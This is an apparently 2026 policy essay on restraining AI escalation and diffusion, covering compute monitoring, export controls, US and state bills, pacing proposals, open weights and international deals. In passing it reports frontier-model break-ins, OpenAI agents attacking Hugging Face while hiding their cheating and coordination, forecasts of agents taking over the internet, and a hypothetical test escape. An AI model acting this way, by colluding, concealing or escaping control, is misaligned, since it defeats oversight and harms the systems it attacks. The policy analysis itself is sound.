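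The reversal also does not show whether the leaders in AI would accept limits. The nuclear powers accepted no firm limits in the NPT, and the leaders in AI have even more reason to refuse them, because data centres bring in revenue, which missiles do not, and also speed up research and support the armed forces.

That resistance might weaken after a bad enough scare. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 persuaded governments to accept much stronger inspections, and Baker expects them to tolerate more burdensome verification if AI starts to look more dangerous. The break-ins by frontier models in 2026 have not yet led to a treaty on compute. Waiting for a worse incident is riskier than it was with Iraq, which didn't yet have a bomb when inspectors learned how close it had come.

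Better training methods could also make the frontier harder to monitor. Kembery describes five trends that weaken any policy built on large amounts of compute: smaller models, models that developers can train unnoticed, models that others can improve after training, training spread over many computers, and open weights. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a language model of a given quality halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 700 in five years, or between about 40 and 4,100 across the range.

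Gains in training efficiency matter less for monitoring the leaders in AI as long as they keep advancing, because they benefit from those gains too and still need the largest sites. The gains would matter much more under a treaty that froze AI at a fixed level of capability. The number of chips needed to exceed that level would keep falling, until a few hundred smuggled chips in an ordinary building might be enough. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on compute or slow the research that makes training more efficient. Counting chips would do little to help them slow that research, since a better method can begin as a few pages of mathematics.

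## Does restraining one kind of spread make the other worse?

Restraining one kind of spread can make the other worse, but it doesn't have to. If a government stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, the company can still use that model to build a stronger one. If a government slows its leading companies, their followers get time to catch up. But the followers also have less to copy, so slowing the frontier can slow diffusion too.

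### What existing measures restrain

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which slows the spread of frontier development to Chinese companies. On 12 June 2026 it also applied export law to finished models, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

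Staged access, in which a developer gives a new model to selected users first, is voluntary. Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder describes as the first public model in the same class. The defenders' head start was therefore short, but the public model had safeguards, and attackers did not get a similar ability from an open-weight model for several more months.

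Three states regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model or limits how capable a model can be.

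The federal government has relied more on agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

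Congress has stronger proposals before it, but none was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Could it block a release? | Could it limit capability growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | House bill | Yes | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Yes, because advanced models would need approval | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Yes | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced on 3 September | Yes | Yes, through a pause and a permanent ban |

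In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also require companies to keep their models' capability growth within set bounds, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

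Of those three, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. METR estimates that the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate held, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

### Why blocking a release doesn't stop the frontier

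A ban on releasing a model mainly restrains diffusion. The developer still has the model and can use it for research, so the gap between private and public systems may grow. A limit on training or automated research restrains escalation and also delays the day when anyone can download the resulting model.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has moved from proposing the first approach towards proposing the second. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that independent testers check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

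The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an uncertified aircraft carries no passengers, while an AI model can help design its successor before anyone outside the company has used it. Testing whether the model can automate research would reveal this danger, but blocking its release wouldn't remove it.

By September, Amodei thought testing was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. More than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is a forecast, and the attack itself did little economic damage.

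Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposes a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

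Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote the September essay, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect its position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now.

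These criticisms are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they don't show that slowing down is a bad idea. People without a stake in Anthropic's profits have proposed stricter slowdowns.

### Ways to slow the leaders

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit AI Futures Project, sets out the most detailed options. The first is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A looser rule would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. They could use the remaining 5% for anything else, including secret work on stronger models.

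Both rules would restrain escalation partly by encouraging one form of diffusion. A company that must use its chips to serve customers will probably lower its prices and sell more access. This would be fairly safe if the company's safeguards worked, but much less safe if customers could easily get around them.

Another of their options would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. At METR's doubling time, a nine-month-old model can do tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest one can, so research would slow down. But the best open-weight models are less than nine months behind the frontier. A foreign competitor outside the rule could therefore have AI researchers at least as good as those the leading American companies were allowed to use.

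In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit risk itself, for example to a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. This limit would let companies advance quickly when they had strong evidence of safety. It also depends on assessors who can estimate such chances, and Lifland and colleagues accept that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse such a subjective test.

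Howard (2026), who co-founded the AI company Answer.AI, makes the simpler proposal that the laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. He argues that the frontier would then stop by definition, without leaving one company far ahead of the rest. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he thinks a leader who does should start with itself, and he criticised Anthropic for using its best model in its own frontier research while restricting others.

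The frontier wouldn't necessarily stop advancing, though. The second-best laboratory could use the leader's model to build a better one and take first place. It would then have to stop using its new model, but the old leader could start using that model. The rule would work well to keep companies closely matched, which would give them more reason to cut precautions. Howard's company would benefit from wider access to the best models, as would most AI companies without one of their own.

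Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Congress had scheduled no vote on it by mid-September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

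Because the ban covers everyone who develops or deploys such a system, it would restrain both kinds of proliferation inside the United States. But its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models may already meet that definition. The modification clause could also cover open-weight models, since anyone can modify them. Sanders and Casar would use treaties and export controls to extend the ban abroad, but until other countries agreed, it would bind only Americans.

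### How fast would followers catch up?

If the leaders stopped and their followers carried on at full speed, the followers would catch up in about as long as they now lag, which is four to seven months for the best open-weight models. But followers may be fast partly because they copy the leaders. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. *America First*, a post on Substack, notes a tension between the common beliefs that China will overtake the United States if Americans slow down and that China has advanced by copying American models.

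A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a follower is L months behind and keeps pace with the leader. A share r of its progress comes from its own work and the rest from copying. If the leader stops, copying contributes less and less as the gap closes, because there is less to learn. If that contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap, the number of months until the follower catches up is:

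L × ln(1/r) / (1 − r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If r is 1, the follower copies nothing and catches up in L months.

| Share of progress from the follower's own work | Time to catch up from four months behind | Time to catch up from seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 9.7 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 18 months |

Even a follower that relied mostly on copying would catch up within a year and a half. It would then have nobody to copy and would continue at its own pace, which in the last two rows is half or a tenth of its earlier speed. If only the leaders halted, they would therefore lose their lead fairly soon, but the halt could still slow worldwide progress for much longer.

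Slowing down would shrink the leaders' advantage less than stopping would. If half of the follower's progress were its own and the leader slowed to three-quarters of its old pace, the gap in progress between them would shrink by half and then hold steady. If the leader slowed to half its old pace or less, it would eventually lose the lead. Amodei's hope that the United States can slow down and stay ahead is therefore plausible if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and the slowdown is modest.

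Nobody knows the real value of r. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether China's progress comes mostly from copying, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That share is evidence of research strength, but it doesn't show how much of a particular model's progress came from distillation.

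Ordinary safety rules would slow AI development less than a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that they could either help or hurt America's position. A few weeks of model testing would use up only part of a lead of several months, but the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could use up far more.

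### Do limits on open weights concentrate power?

If governments stopped the release of powerful open-weight models, users would depend on the few companies that sell access to closed ones. The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June showed the risk of this dependence, because one government letter cut off every customer in the world. People who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

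It is less certain that open-weight models restrain the leaders' power. They give customers an alternative and let outsiders study how a model works. But they are months behind the frontier, so they would do little to stop a company or government that used a much stronger private system to seize control. Most of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, so an American law against releasing weights wouldn't apply to their developers.

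In the same July statement, Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argues that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition without stopping terrorists or the Chinese army. He instead wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested before release. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

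The same tests would affect open and closed models differently. A closed model with dangerous abilities could pass if its safeguards worked, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open one. Unless researchers find a reliable way to leave out the dangerous abilities, testing would in practice stop the release of weights above some level of capability. That might be the right result, but it would also help Anthropic, which sells closed models.

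American companies could instead release safer open-weight models, which would make businesses and researchers less dependent on both Chinese models and closed ones. This would do little against misuse, because an attacker would still pick the most helpful model available, wherever it came from. Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods worked and Chinese developers adopted them, the benefit would be much larger.

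In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez accept that powerful open-weight models could help people do great harm and that a few companies could gain too much power, but argue that avoiding one danger doesn't require accepting the other. They propose well-funded public-interest institutions that would do frontier research, train experts, advise governments, and share knowledge without necessarily publishing weights. Companies now mostly decide alone which outsiders can study their models, and under this proposal they no longer could.

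This would help regulators, who currently depend on the companies for much of what they know. Asawa and Gonzalez are academic researchers who want better funding for work like their own, so they have an interest too, though a smaller one than a company selling models has. Their proposal also doesn't fully avoid the trade-off, because an institution able to do frontier research could become another competitor at the frontier, and it would have more secrets to protect as it trained more people. If it only studied other developers' models, it would add less to the competition but might learn less.

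### Do chip controls slow a rival or encourage open release?

Chip controls restrain diffusion between countries, and they may also slow escalation by limiting how many developers can train frontier models. Despite smuggling, the controls have helped keep China far behind on compute, but its models are only months behind.

Scarce compute encourages labs to be more efficient. According to the Brookings Institution, Chinese labs are trying to get more performance out of limited compute and to make their models cheaper to run. China is also trying to produce nearly every part of the chip supply chain itself. If the labs release their more efficient models with open weights, people everywhere can run them more cheaply, including people who want to misuse them.

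Chip controls might also encourage Chinese companies to publish weights. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can still win users by letting them run its models on their own hardware. This link is mostly conjecture. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which fits the idea, but Meta released its Llama weights when it had plenty of chips. Companies also release weights to attract developers or to weaken competitors that charge for access.

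The United States could also try to limit copying. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify and punish foreign organisations that distil American models without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026, according to CNAS (2026). In the formula above, a crackdown on distillation would reduce the part of a follower's progress that comes from copying, so the leaders could slow down more without losing their lead.

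Restraining diffusion could also lengthen the leader's lead. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could put the United States 12 to 24 months ahead. At METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, the leader's AI could do tasks 10 times as long as its rival's with a 12-month lead, and about 100 times as long with a 24-month lead. A longer lead would give defenders more time but also raise the risks of a coup and of war. Whether the controls reduce the total danger depends on whether the leader uses the time to be careful.

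### Strategies that address both

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines the threat of sabotage between leading states, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with non-proliferation towards everyone else. A state would start with cyberattacks on a rival's project and attack its data centres only if necessary. The leading states would also track AI chips as they do nuclear material, and protect the weights of dangerous models from theft. When the paper was published, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers. Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in AI companies.

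The strategy's main strength is that it doesn't require rivals to trust one another. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage, and all would benefit from keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. But deterrence needs a threshold that every state can recognise, and AI progress has no obvious one. A state might strike too early because it misjudged a rival's progress, or too late because the decisive step was a better training method that satellites couldn't detect.

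The two halves of the strategy can also work against each other. Better security keeps thieves from copying a model, but it also makes a laboratory harder for a rival state to spy on and sabotage. If security were good enough to stop the Chinese government, China could no longer rely on sabotage to restrain the United States, but weaker security would leave the most dangerous models vulnerable to theft. A state might stop criminals without stopping other states, but that level of security would be hard to get right.

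*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) relies more on rewards. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that joined them, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Amodei's coalition of democracies is similar, though he puts more weight on military strength.

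Unlike chip controls alone, this plan would restrain the leaders as well as the followers, and it would give other countries a reason to accept limits. It would work only if the leaders regulated themselves, which Congress has not yet done. China would probably object, as it would to a freeze on compute. Sharing technology can also backfire, as India's 1974 nuclear test showed. The coalition could reduce that danger by sharing access to closed models or to data centres it controlled, because it could withdraw that access later. This arrangement would leave its partners less independent.

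### What governments have begun to discuss

President Trump hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping, for a state visit in September 2026, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay, along with steps towards further cooperation. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for instance if an AI system escaped from a test and broke into the other country's networks. But the hotline doesn't limit training or the release of weights.

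Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

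Human oversight could restrain the frontier if governments defined it strictly enough to rule out fully automated AI research. Independent checks could restrain diffusion if they applied before developers released model weights. Neither is certain, because negotiators haven't yet settled what "human oversight" and "independent checks" would require. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may ask other countries for commitments that its own developers aren't yet legally bound to keep.
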